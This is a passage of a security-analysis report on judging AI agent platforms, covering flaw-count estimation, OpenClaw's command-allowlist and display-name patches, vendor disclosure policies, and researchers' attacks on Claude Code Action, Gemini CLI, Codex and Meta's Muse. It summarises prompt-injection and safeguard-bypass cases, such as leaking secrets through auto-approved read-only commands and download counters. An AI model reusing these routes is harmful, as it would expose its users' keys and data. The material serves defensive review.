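Geer proposes hiring three or more independent testing firms, which would show whether some pairs find the same flaws suspiciously often. He also cites a 1993 study of design reviews that advises grouping flaws by how hard they are to find and making a separate estimate for each group. For an agent platform, one team could use an AI scanner and the other could have people read the code, or the teams could at least use models from different companies.

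An outsider can't do the calculation from OpenClaw's public advisories, because they don't show which flaws several people found independently. A count of duplicates among the closed reports would help, but later reporters may have known about the earlier finding. Results from two commissioned searches would be better.

A team can also estimate the original number of flaws from two successive searches. If it finds 58 flaws, the maintainers fix them, and an equal effort then finds 28, the number of flaws has apparently fallen to 28/58 of what it was. The starting number was therefore 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112. These are the OpenBSD figures, and Geer thinks this is the best way to read *Milk or Wine*. The estimate leaves about 26 original flaws undiscovered, compared with 42 from the statistical model, and the difference gives an idea of how uncertain both are. The method fails if developers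 add flaws between the searches, as they did at OpenClaw in the spring.

Capture-recapture is probably more useful for comparing versions than for estimating the total number of flaws. If the same two teams search the January and June versions with the same tools and hours, both estimates will be too low, but by a similar proportion. A fall from 120 to 60 would then be good evidence of improvement even if neither number is right. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* also revisits Geer's idea now that AI searches are becoming cheap. HackerOne runs bug bounties, so it benefits when companies believe that many flaws remain.

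### Measuring changes in the design

Some improvements make flaws less harmful without reducing their number. OpenBSD's developers added protections of this kind, and Ozment and Schechter point out that their count doesn't reflect this. A sandbox that is on by default would have the same effect in an agent platform. An outsider can check design claims by comparing the attack surfaces of two releases, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in.

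| What to count | How to count it | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tools enabled by default | List what a new agent can use before the owner changes any setting | One tool that runs shell commands can do more damage than ten that only read the calendar |
| Listening services | Ask the operating system which programs accept connections, and whether they accept them from other machines | Developers may have merged three services into one that does the same work |
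| Dependencies | Count every outside package that the installer downloads, including packages that other packages need | A package may have moved into a plugin that most users install |
| Lines of privileged code | Count the code that runs with the owner's full rights, leaving out comments and tests | Developers may have added code for a new security check |

The tester should install both releases on identical clean machines, accept every default and save the results. Vincent Koc, chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation, told GitHub that the maintainers had reduced the core's dependencies, which anyone can check by comparing the package lists of an early and a recent release.

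A lower line count is only weak evidence of fewer flaws. Ozment and Schechter compared the amount of new code in eight OpenBSD releases with the number of flaws it introduced and found no statistically significant link, although eight releases may be too few to reveal one. Which part shrank also matters. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw's Gateway had more high and critical advisories by mid-April than any other part, so removing a service from it would probably help more than removing the same number of lines from the settings screen. But a part without advisories isn't necessarily safe, since three parts of OpenClaw that had none in the February snapshot had six between them by April.

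Plugins run with the Gateway's rights, so the count of privileged lines should include their code, and the count of dependencies should include their packages. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with each release set up to do the same job, for example to answer messages on WhatsApp, read a mailbox and browse the web. If the early release could do all that without plugins and the later one needs three, the later release's counts should include those three.

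## Checking that fixes hold and reach users

Any estimate of how many flaws remain relies on the assumption that the published fixes worked. Some fixes block one way of exploiting a flaw but leave others open, and even a perfect fix doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. An outsider can check whether fixes work mostly by reading code, and whether users have them mostly by measuring installations.

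### Reading a patch

On an open-source platform, judging a single fix takes five steps:

1. Follow the advisory's link to the patch and read what the developers removed, added or moved.
2. Write down in one sentence why the flaw existed, and ask whether the patch removes that cause or only the route the reporter used.
3. Look for a regression test, an automatic check that fails if the old flaw comes back.
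4. Watch for later advisories in the same component and see whether they have the same cause.
5. Note the dates of the report, the fix and the release.

Anyone who also wants to try the attack should do so only on their own installation, with invented data and test accounts. Probing someone else's server without permission is illegal in many countries, even if the server is obviously out of date.

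Thirteen OpenClaw advisories came from the same display-name mistake, and its repairs are examples of good patches. Suwansathit and colleagues go through two of the repairs line by line. In the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, the patch deleted the display name from the function that checks senders. That function can no longer compare names, and if another part of the program still expects a match by name, the developers get an error before they can release the program. The patch removes the cause in this adapter, but the other adapters needed their own patches.

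The Telegram patch shows why step 3 means reading the test as well as finding it. OpenClaw already had a test to check that a person on the owner's list got through by username, and it passed while the flaw was there. The developers renamed that test and reversed it, so it now passes only if the software blocks the message. A project can have thousands of passing tests and still be insecure, because the tests check for the behavior the developers intended, and here that behavior was the flaw.

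A patch that adds a list of forbidden things is usually weaker. OpenClaw's sandbox used to pass its settings straight to Docker, the container software, so a bad setting could give the container control of the host. The repair added 691 lines and removed six, and its core is a new 208-line module that prevents certain host folders from being shared with the container. This was a real improvement on having no check, but the list protects only the folders on it, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The guard on sensitive settings, described earlier, failed because its list had become outdated. The size of a patch doesn't indicate its quality either, since the Nextcloud Talk repair worked by deleting code.

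Some patches depend partly on the model. One OpenClaw agent can send a message to another, and the receiving agent used to store it as if a user had typed it. The patched code records where each message came from and keeps messages from other agents out of the agent's long-term memory. The patch also adds a short label telling the model that the message came from another agent. The model may not act on the label, so this part of the fix is less reliable.

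The patch for CVE-2026-27001 has a similar limit. OpenClaw put the name of its working folder into the model's instructions unchecked, and a name containing line breaks or invisible control characters could disturb the structure of those instructions. The patch strips out such characters, but the name still reaches the model, and somebody else may have chosen its wording. Suwansathit and colleagues found four advisories in which outside data got into the prompt, through chat-channel descriptions, log headers, link names and folder paths. They trace all four to the design habit of treating such data as information and never as possible instructions. Stripping out characters doesn't change that habit, though stopping there may still be sensible in this case because an attacker rarely gets to name the folder.

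### One assumption and 77 advisories

The clearest example of patches that close attack routes comes from the part of OpenClaw that checks commands against the owner's list of permitted ones. It accounts for 77 of the 470 advisories Suwansathit and colleagues studied. They attribute this concentration to a single assumption, that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text.

Between 22 and 24 February 2026 the maintainers patched three ways around the list:

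- The checker and the shell disagreed about how to read certain line breaks, so the checker could miss a command hidden inside another.
- Some programs contain many smaller programs, and the owner's approval of the outer one also covered whatever ran inside it.
- The list of forbidden options had only their full names, while the programs also accept shortened ones.

The maintainers patched these as three separate bugs. Each patch is sound for its own bug and makes the checker reject uncertain cases. For the second, they had to write a new module because the old code could not represent a program that contains others. None of the patches removes the assumption, since the checker still evaluates a command by its text. A vendor could therefore truthfully report three repairs even though the one cause behind all three bugs remains.

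Later advisories fit that reading but don't prove it. Of the component's 77 advisories, 31 came after the February snapshot, at about the time of these patches or later. Some of the 31 may have had other causes, and reporters may have filed some before the patches came out. Reading the 31 and marking those that stem from the same assumption would take a day or two and would test the maintainers' work better than the component's falling share of all advisories does.

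Suwansathit and colleagues recommend replacing the text comparison with a checker that interprets a command the way the shell will. That is the right direction, but the three specific measures they list are already in the patches, so they wouldn't stop a fourth route around the check. Refusing every command that the checker can't fully interpret would be more general, though it would block some harmless ones. A sandbox that is on by default would help more, because it would limit the damage from a command that got past the checker.

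### Novee's three rounds with Anthropic

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. The Claude Code Action runs it automatically on GitHub, for example to label new issues or review pull requests (proposed code changes). On a public project, strangers can open both, and the agent reads what they write while running in a job that often has access to passwords and keys.

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee Security, attacked this arrangement in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. He used each company's default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless user. He described the work in July 2026 in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* and gave the details in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

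Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged found three flaws in the Claude Code Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic's 23 checks for dangerous commands treated one option as harmless text, but another program took it as the name of a program to run, which let Meged run any code he liked. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell, he got secrets out with commands that only read data, which the agent approved automatically. In the last round, he leaked them through the public download counters of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

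Anthropic's patches helped him choose his next target. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," he told Help Net Security. He says each patch closed the hole he had reported. But the attacks became harder to detect with every round, and the last one made no connection to an attacker's server and left no logs.

The possible damage seems to have shrunk, however. The first flaw let an attacker run any program, while the last one let data leak. An assessment dated 23 June 2026 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316*, the record for the last flaw, rates its technical impact as "partial", with no known exploitation and no easy way to automate an attack. So Anthropic's patches made the product safer but left the underlying cause in place. Someone who knew only that a researcher had broken the tool three times, or only that all three reports were closed, would miss either the improvement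 or the remaining cause.

Meged attributes the problem to the software around the model. One component decides that something is safe, and a later component relies on that decision when it no longer holds. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until the next step posts its output on a public page. In his view, a lasting fix would check safety again at the point of use, and users can look for the same weakness by tracing where an agent's output goes after a person or program approves it.

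He also criticises the way companies pay for reports. A bug bounty rewards one specific finding, so a vendor can pay generously each time and still treat every flaw as an isolated case. Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay and sees no bad faith, but he argues that the payment suggests to outsiders that the matter is closed. He builds automated attack-testing agents at Novee, which gives the company a commercial interest in the idea that one-off fixes are not enough. His argument still holds up, because the three rounds happened and the patches are there to compare. Anthropic itself may not have considered the problem solved, since a company can pay for a finding while it plans a bigger change. A list of paid bounties is best read as an incomplete list of the routes a vendor has closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that vendors have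 paid some bounties without publishing anything.

### How the three vendors responded

Meged prefers Google's response. He says Google titled its advisory for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, "Update to the Trust Model", which presents the problem as one of design. OSV's copy, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has a more ordinary title about bypasses, but it describes a design change and has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

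Gemini CLI used to trust its working folder whenever it ran without a person present, so it loaded settings that a stranger might have supplied. Since version 0.39.1, the owner has to declare the folder trusted first. The new version also applies the owner's detailed list of permitted commands in a mode that skips approval prompts, where the old version ignored it. Google accepted that these changes would break some users' automated jobs, which a vendor would normally avoid if a narrower patch seemed good enough.

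Witts describes another weakness in Gemini CLI that OSV's advisory doesn't mention, in which a program started by the agent could read secrets belonging to the agent's own process. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, but a reader who has only the advisory can't confirm that for this one. A researcher's account is worth comparing with the vendor's notice point by point, because one notice may cover several findings and describe only some of them.

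Two stages of an automated job for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shared a folder. An attacker could leave instructions there in the first stage, and the second stage, which had more privileges, trusted them. OpenAI removed the cause in its own setup by splitting the job into isolated parts, but a team that has built a similar job with a shared folder should check whether the change covers theirs.

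Anthropic added new security features to Claude Code, according to Witts, and published an advisory for the last finding, in which it thanks Novee. It responded to the Black Hat findings by saying that the software worked "as designed", according to a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*. That answer makes little sense if it was about one of the flaws Anthropic had patched and paid for. If it was about behaviour Anthropic has decided to keep, users need to know which behaviour, because no patch will come. A customer could reasonably ask the company in writing what it was referring to.

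### Later findings in the same component

Other teams kept finding flaws in the Claude Code Action during 2026. In January, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported that an attacker could take over some public repositories by opening a single issue, according to The Hacker News (2026). In February, Tenable (2026) reported that the action loaded settings from the proposed change under review and ran programs that a stranger had named in them. In June, Microsoft (2026) separately reported that the agent's file-reading tool could reach sensitive files on the machine running the job.

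CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 of the action, which came out long after the fixes for RyotaK's and Tenable's reports. The action is supposed to ignore anything written after a trusted person has approved a run, but in some cases it took the cut-off time from something a less trusted person did. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.5, or high. Meged described this kind of mistake, in which a decision about trust made for one event is applied to another, so the general problem was probably still there in August.

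Publicity probably explains part of this series of findings, so the causes matter more than the number.

Searching by component also misses related flaws in other components and products. Check Point, another security company, reported flaws in Claude Code itself over several months of 2025. In ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers*, its researchers explain that settings files inside a downloaded project could take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Tenable found much the same mistake in the Claude Code Action, and Google fixed a version of it in Gemini CLI. After seeing this cause three times in two companies' products, an outsider has good reason to look for it in a fourth product, whatever its advisories contain.

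A fix can also need a second attempt. Noma Labs found that a malicious web page in the preview pane of Claude Code Desktop could read a programmer's private keys and send them away. The pane had three layers of protection, but the path it used for large files lacked one of them. Anthropic blocked the direct way of reading files, the researchers found another, and Anthropic then released a fuller fix, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. When a product has two paths to the same result, a reviewer should check that the patch covers both.

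### Time from report to release

Vendors like to quote how quickly they fix things, but the figure depends on which fix they mean. RyotaK reported a flaw in January, and Anthropic repaired its core within four days. Further hardening continued through the spring, and The Hacker News gives 1.0.94 as the version with the fixes. In version 1.0.78, Anthropic fixed a flaw that Tenable had reported on 12 February. Going by the version numbers, the last repairs for the January report came out after the repair for the February one. The four-day figure is accurate for the worst part of RyotaK's flaw, but users waited much longer for full protection.

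The start date matters just as much. An outsider should count from the day the reporter told the vendor. Advisories often leave this date out, but researchers' write-ups usually include it. Counting from the public announcement can make the delay look like zero, because researchers who cooperate with a vendor wait for the fix before publishing.

Averages have a worse problem, because they leave out flaws that haven't been fixed. Suppose a vendor receives ten reports, fixes four in five days each, and still has six open after 60 days. The average time to fix is five days, but more than half of the reports have waited at least 60. A fair summary would give the median time to fix across all reports, counting open ones as still waiting, and the number still open after 90 days.

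Privately reported flaws can far outnumber public ones. Alt Security looked for flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the company had made public, but not for many of the dozens it had reported privately. Anyone who checked only the public list would have concluded that the software's makers had fixed everything. Some of the private reports may have been recent, so the missing fixes don't prove neglect, but only the vendor or the reporter can say how many of the reported flaws have been fixed.

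It helps to separate serious flaws from minor ones and to compare a vendor with its own earlier record. If the median time to fix high-severity reports fell from 30 days in spring to ten in autumn, and the share still open didn't rise, the vendor has become faster. Faster fixes aren't necessarily better, as the rounds with Novee show.

### Which copies have the fix

Once a fix is released, it still has to reach every copy in use, whatever its version and settings. Anthropic's advisory for the last Novee finding says that users with standard automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to update manually. GitLab's copy of the notice lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

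Copies of an agent inside other products are easy to overlook. Red Hat, which sells business software built on open source, ships Claude Code 2.1.138, an affected version, in a component of its OpenShift Dev Spaces product. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the fix as "Fix deferred" and offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards. Red Hat customers may therefore still be running a vulnerable version even though Anthropic can truthfully say that it has fixed the flaw.

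Google's advisory shows how users can block a fix without meaning to. The Gemini CLI action normally fetches the newest version each time it runs, but teams commonly specify a version to avoid unexpected changes. A team that specified a flawed version stays on it until somebody edits the file that names it.

OpenClaw's maintainers also don't control the projects derived from it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, sorts more than 50 of them. If a derived project contains OpenClaw's code, a fix reaches its users only when that project's own maintainers copy it over. Removing a malicious add-on, or skill, from OpenClaw's registry also doesn't by itself delete the copies that people have already installed, because OpenClaw saves skills into a folder on the user's machine. Li and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills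 among the 2,857 on the registry, and later reports raised the total to 1,184.

The best evidence on uptake would be the vendor's own figures for the versions in use, such as "80% of active copies had the fix within 14 days". Vendors whose products update themselves can usually produce this figure, and customers should ask for it. For open-source software, npm shows how many times each version was downloaded in the past week, so an outsider can record the counts weekly and see how fast downloads of old versions decline. Downloads are only a rough guide, because an automated system may fetch the same version hundreds of times, and an old copy that is left in place isn't counted. The figures therefore probably overstate uptake.

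### Defaults after an upgrade

A vendor may announce a safer default that applies only to new installations. Upgrades often keep the owner's existing settings because changing them could break things, so the earliest users can be left with the original, less secure settings.

OpenClaw's maintainers handled this carefully in their Telegram patch. Owners had listed trusted people by username, and those entries would have stopped working under the new rule. The maintainers added a function to the project's repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the permanent number of its current holder. Owners have to run the command themselves and should still check the result, because a username may now belong to someone else.

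Google chose a fix that breaks automated jobs that relied on the old trust in Gemini CLI. These jobs stop loading their settings until someone changes the jobs, and according to OSV's text, some may fail without any message. The owner can restore the old behaviour with a single setting. Google intends it for jobs with trusted input, or for other jobs once the owner has hardened them, but someone rushing to repair a broken job could paste it in and lose the fix's protection.

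An outsider can test this on a clean machine by installing the version from before the change, setting it up in the normal way, upgrading it, and comparing its settings with those of a fresh copy of the new version. Each difference is a protection that new users have and existing users may lack, or the reverse. Meged advises companies that use agents to "read the defaults, not the documentation". For OpenClaw, the comparison should include the sandbox, the approval prompts, and whether the Gateway accepts connections from other machines.

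### Counting exposed servers

Several security companies have counted the copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet can reach. Their totals differ more than elevenfold.

| Company | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | Copies that its internet-wide scan found at the end of January 2026 |
| SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | Reachable copies in February, of which it judged 15,200 open to remote code execution |
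| Cyera | About 245,000 | Publicly reachable servers, at a later date |

Each company has its own way of recognising OpenClaw and its own rules for counting, so the three figures don't measure growth from 21,639 to 245,000, although the number of users did rise quickly over these months. One machine can appear at several addresses, and a total that combines two scanners' results counts some machines twice. Some of the servers may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A scan also misses every copy behind a home router, which is probably where most personal assistants run.

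A reachable server may still require a password. Its exposure is still a bad sign, because OpenClaw's security policy excludes exposing the software to the public internet, and a login flaw of the kind the Gateway has had would affect these copies first.

SecurityScorecard found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, of which 15,200 (about 11%) were open to an attack that lets a stranger run programs on the machine. That share is its most useful figure for judging fixes. If SecurityScorecard repeated the scan with the same method and found 3%, that would be good evidence that fixes were reaching exposed users. A fall in the total number of copies alone could mean that people had secured their servers or that they had lost interest in OpenClaw.

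Scanners commonly classify a server by the version number it discloses. The fix for CVE-2026-41335 stopped OpenClaw's control interface from disclosing that number, so updated copies may be harder to classify in later scans. Anyone repeating such a scan should report how many servers they couldn't identify, and either leave those out of the percentage or show them separately.

### Attacks after the patch

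Attackers often use a flaw long after the fix is out. Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had a maximum-severity flaw, CVE-2025-59528, that let attackers run their own code on the server. The maintainers released a fix in September 2025. VulnCheck, the company that assigned CVE numbers to many of OpenClaw's flaws, reported the first attacks in April 2026, when thousands of Flowise servers were still reachable from the internet. Attacks that late work because users haven't installed the fix, so they don't show that the patch was bad.

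An outsider can tell a bad patch from slow uptake by finding out which version the victims were running. If attackers got into copies that already had the fix, the fix failed or there was a second way in. If all the victims ran older versions, the fix worked, and the fair criticism is of the vendor's update system and warnings. Attack reports often leave out the version, so the outsider may need to email the researchers who found the attacks.

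The KEV catalogue, CISA's list of exploited flaws, is the easiest place to check for attacks on agent platforms. For example, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the agent-building tool Langflow, in May 2025, about five weeks after the fixed version was released. The catalogue is free to download and can be searched by vendor and product. A search should include the platform's old names, its add-ons and the outside packages it depends on. For each hit, comparing the date of the fix with the date of the listing can help show whether attacks began before or after the fix. Attacks may have begun weeks before the listing, because CISA adds a flaw only after it learns of them.

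A platform's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. In March 2026 about two thirds of OpenClaw's advisories had no CVE number, so CISA couldn't have listed those flaws even if attackers had been using them.

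## Judging vendors that publish few or no advisories

Every check so far starts from a public notice, and an agent that runs on its vendor's own servers may never get one. When the vendor fixes a flaw, customers install nothing, so there is no new version number and no patch for outsiders to read. The old version also disappears, so outsiders can't run the same attack on the old and new versions.

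Hosting has one security advantage because a fix reaches every customer at once or within days, so outdated copies, a problem for OpenClaw's users, are rare. A hosted agent can therefore improve faster than an open-source one, but it can also get worse, and either change can happen without any public sign.

### Why the notice was optional

For years, cloud companies disclosed flaws they had repaired only if customers had to act. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the reasoning was that customers with nothing to install needed no further information to stay secure. This reasoning is poor because a repair does nothing about past attacks. A company whose mail was open to outsiders in May needs to know in June, so that it can check its logs, change its passwords and perhaps warn its clients.

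The CVE rules used to support the custom. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) reports that a 2019 rule allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw if customers or others in the industry had to act. According to a post in The Mail Archive, for a time only the provider could request or assign such a number.

The current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, don't let a CNA refuse a CVE number just because the product is a cloud service. They recommend disclosing seriously harmful flaws even if customers don't need to take any action. The CVE Program requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records for products that exist only on the vendor's servers, so an outsider can filter the CVE list by that tag and the vendor's name.

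Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, in SecurityWeek, reported that Google Cloud followed late that year. Amazon's cloud business was also issuing them. Microsoft has continued to do so. Security Point Break (2026), a small security blog, describes eight Microsoft CVEs from a single batch in May 2026, all for services that Microsoft runs itself and none with known attacks.

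Microsoft's cloud CVE count would therefore rise from mid-2024 even if its services hadn't changed. Anyone comparing a hosted vendor's early and recent records should first find out when the vendor started publishing CVEs, and for which severities.

Under the August rules, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should also not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique doesn't work at all or has a specific flaw. A filter that catches most prompt injections fits that description fairly well. So a successful prompt injection against a hosted agent may never get a CVE number, however much data it exposes.

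### Reading Google's bulletins

Google publishes more than most companies about its hosted AI services. Entry GCP-2025-059 in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its Agent Platform is a good example of a notice for a hosted product. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that some answers from other companies' models, including Claude, were going to the wrong recipients. Google's own models were unaffected. The entry explains that internal relay servers had mishandled one kind of request, and it gives the hour when Google finished the repair for each group of models, starting with Claude on 26 September and ending on the evening of 28 September. Google published the bulletin on 21 October, 28 days after the discovery, and added a link to the CVE record the next day.

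The entry also omits when the fault began and how many customers' answers were misdirected, and it describes the number of those answers only as "limited". Google writes that it added tests and monitoring to catch the fault if it recurs, but outsiders can't read those tests, whereas they could read the ones for OpenClaw's Telegram patch. Google rated the severity "medium", though a customer whose confidential answer went to a stranger might rate it higher.

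Google Cloud has a second bulletin page for the same platform, with four entries between October 2023 and February 2026. The two published on 20 February 2026 are confusing. GCP-2026-012 says customers don't need to do anything, yet it gives a range of version numbers, as if for software that people install. GCP-2026-011 describes its flaw as being in an exclusively hosted service, although customers are instructed to update a software package. A customer who read only that description could easily skip the update.

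Four entries in 28 months are weak evidence of a secure platform, because neither page covers every Google agent product. Google also fixed a flaw in Agentspace, a hosted agent service since renamed Gemini Enterprise. The public reference in NVD's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) is the product's release notes. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) attributes the flaw to predictable names for the service's storage areas, which let an attacker claim a name before the customer did. GCP-2026-012, which came out two weeks later, has the same cause in a different service. Someone reading only one of these sources would miss the repetition, which is a better clue to Google's engineering habits than the number of bulletins.

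### The wait between fix and notice

Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*, a feed for all its cloud products, often gives the date Google fixed a flaw, as in eight bulletins published between 26 August and 28 October 2026. None of them lists any action for customers to take, and most concern a service for connecting business applications, so they show how Google handles flaws in hosted services in general.

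| Bulletin | Severity | Repaired | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCP-2026-056 | Critical | 1 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 117 |
| GCP-2026-059 | High | 11 December 2025 | 4 September 2026 | 267 |
| GCP-2026-064 | Critical | 17 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 103 |
| GCP-2026-065 | Critical | 28 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 92 |
| GCP-2026-066 | High | 30 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 90 |
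| GCP-2026-068 | High | 27 August 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 48 |
| GCP-2026-073 | High | 31 August 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 56 |
| GCP-2026-074 | Critical | 11 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 47 |

The median delay between repairing a flaw and announcing it is 91 days. A vendor with a similar delay can point to three months with few or no new bulletins while it still has three months of repaired flaws to announce. As with OpenClaw's CVE records, it helps to group the flaws by repair date and ignore the most recent quarter.

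The delays look shorter towards the bottom of the table, possibly because recent flaws with long delays haven't been announced yet. If Google repairs a flaw in August and takes 267 days to announce it, the flaw won't appear until the following spring. A fair comparison would use flaws repaired in the same part of each year, such as the first half, after allowing enough time for the slow announcements to come out.

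Third-party vulnerability databases can fill some gaps. Kovacs mentions one that Wiz, a cloud security company, has kept since 2022. By late 2024 it listed nearly 200 flaws in cloud services, going back to 2008.

### A checklist for disclosure practice

If a vendor publishes few or no advisories, its rules for handling vulnerability reports are worth reading next. They show whether outsiders would learn of security flaws, though not whether the product is secure.

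1. *Reporting channel.* Can anybody send a report, or only researchers the vendor has invited?
2. *Legal protection.* Does the vendor promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules, or report them to the police?
3. *Scope.* Does the vendor accept reports of prompt injection, and on what conditions?
4. *Time limits.* Does it commit to a date for a first answer, for a repair and for publication?
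5. *CNA status.* Can it assign CVE numbers, and does it do so for its hosted services?
6. *Bulletins.* Does it publish dated notices that include the day of the repair?
7. *Credit.* Does it name the people who found each flaw?
8. *Permission to publish.* May the finder write about the flaw once the vendor has fixed it?

For a hosted agent, the last question matters most, since the finder's account is often the only detailed record. The August CVE rules help by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request a CVE number without terms that restrict the information needed to publish the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first whether to assign a number, and the finder can go to another CNA.

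A dated copy of the answers is also worth saving, as with OpenClaw's security policy, because a change in scope affects how many reports the vendor receives.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and its disclosure policy covers most of the list. Under the policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, credits finders who ask for it, and keeps a public page of its CVEs. It asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix, then agrees on a publication date with them. The policy sets no deadline for the fix, so a finder who follows it could wait a long time to publish.

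OpenAI's policy is to generally assign CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, but "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". Its public CVE page therefore mostly covers programs that customers install, and hardly covers the hosted agents, where most of the data is. The policy also applies only to flaws found outside OpenAI's normal internal security work, and it excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI could fix dozens of flaws on its servers in a year without adding an entry to that page.

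That sentence seems to conflict with the CVE rules on cloud services. OpenAI could answer that "generally" allows exceptions for serious cases, and that the rules only recommend disclosure. Either way, finders have a remedy once a flaw is public, because the CVE rules let a supervising body have another CNA assign the CVE ID.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent into doing harm or leaking data, and the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold keeps out flukes, but it also excludes attacks that matter. An attacker can send 20 emails in a minute, and an attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

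OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026, after these rules came out. The March text lists the browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", which seems wide enough to include Dots, but a researcher would do well to get written confirmation before testing one.

### Meta's rules

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 and opened its bug bounty to everyone the same day, after a private round. The bounty pays up to $300,000 for a report, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). The program clearly covers prompt injection, and the payments are large enough to attract skilled people.

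Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, also describes the design at launch. Each user gets a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. The agent runs in an isolated part of it, never sees the user's real passwords, and reaches the outside world only through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it can't override. If Meta later announces that Muse has become safer, outsiders can use this description as a dated baseline and ask which of these barriers Meta added to or changed. Researchers can test the barriers on their own accounts within the bounty's rules.

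In terms that predate Muse, Meta promises not to sue researchers or involve the police if it decides, "in its sole discretion", that they have followed all the rules. It also promises not to pursue clear accidents or good-faith violations. These promises bind only Meta. An agent like Muse connects to email services, shops and other companies' systems, so a researcher who tests the whole chain may need permission from several companies.

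Meta sets stricter time limits for other companies than for itself. Its published policy sets a 90-day window before Meta discloses a flaw it finds in another company's code, with an extension where a release schedule calls for one. The policy doesn't apply to flaws in Meta's own products, and refers people who find those to the bounty programme.

### Three reports that produced little or no public notice

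The first case is a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents. Zenity, an AI security company, found that one click on a crafted link could have set up an agent under an attacker's control, with an employee's access to connected apps and no approval prompts. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026), OpenAI had dealt with the flaw by 8 June 2026, and Zenity published the details in July. The flaw was on OpenAI's side, so under OpenAI's policy it wouldn't normally get a CVE number. OpenAI had also announced that it would retire the tool involved, Agent Builder, on 30 November, so outsiders can no longer test whether the repair was good.

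The second case involves two vendors, OpenAI and Discourse, the open-source company whose software runs OpenAI's help forum. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron combined a weakness in OpenAI's login system with one in Discourse's software and got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. According to the timeline in Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the report, which is very fast. It later paid $6,500 and marked the report as resolved. Discourse published an advisory with a GHSA identifier and update instructions.

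The part of the problem in open-source code has an entry in a public database, but the part in OpenAI's login system is on record mainly because the finders wrote about it. OpenAI said it limited the award to its own side because testing against the forum was "explicitly excluded" from its bounty. That is fair to Discourse, which hadn't agreed to the test. But real attackers don't respect such limits, and limiting a bounty to the vendor's own systems makes it less likely that anyone will report a chain like this one.

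The third case is Meta's Muse. On 25 September 2026, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual computer and its emails and files. An outside researcher had reported the flaw through the bug bounty, but the public learned of it because the news site The Information had seen an internal incident report. In that report, Meta had first rated the flaw at the third-highest of five severity levels.

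In Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, a Meta spokesperson said that staff had miscategorised the flaw and later lowered its rating by one level. The attack also needed the user to ask Muse about a malicious web page and then click "allow" on a security notice. Meta responded by making the warning clearer. The company may well be right that the risk was modest, but users still have to make the right choice, and people often click "allow". With an open-source project, an outsider could at least have compared the old and new warnings. The dispute over severity also shows why outsiders shouldn't infer a trend from a vendor's internal ratings, even leaked ones.

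A fourth possibility is that the vendor calls the behaviour intended and closes the report, as Anthropic did when it answered the Black Hat findings with "as designed".

### What Meta published in November

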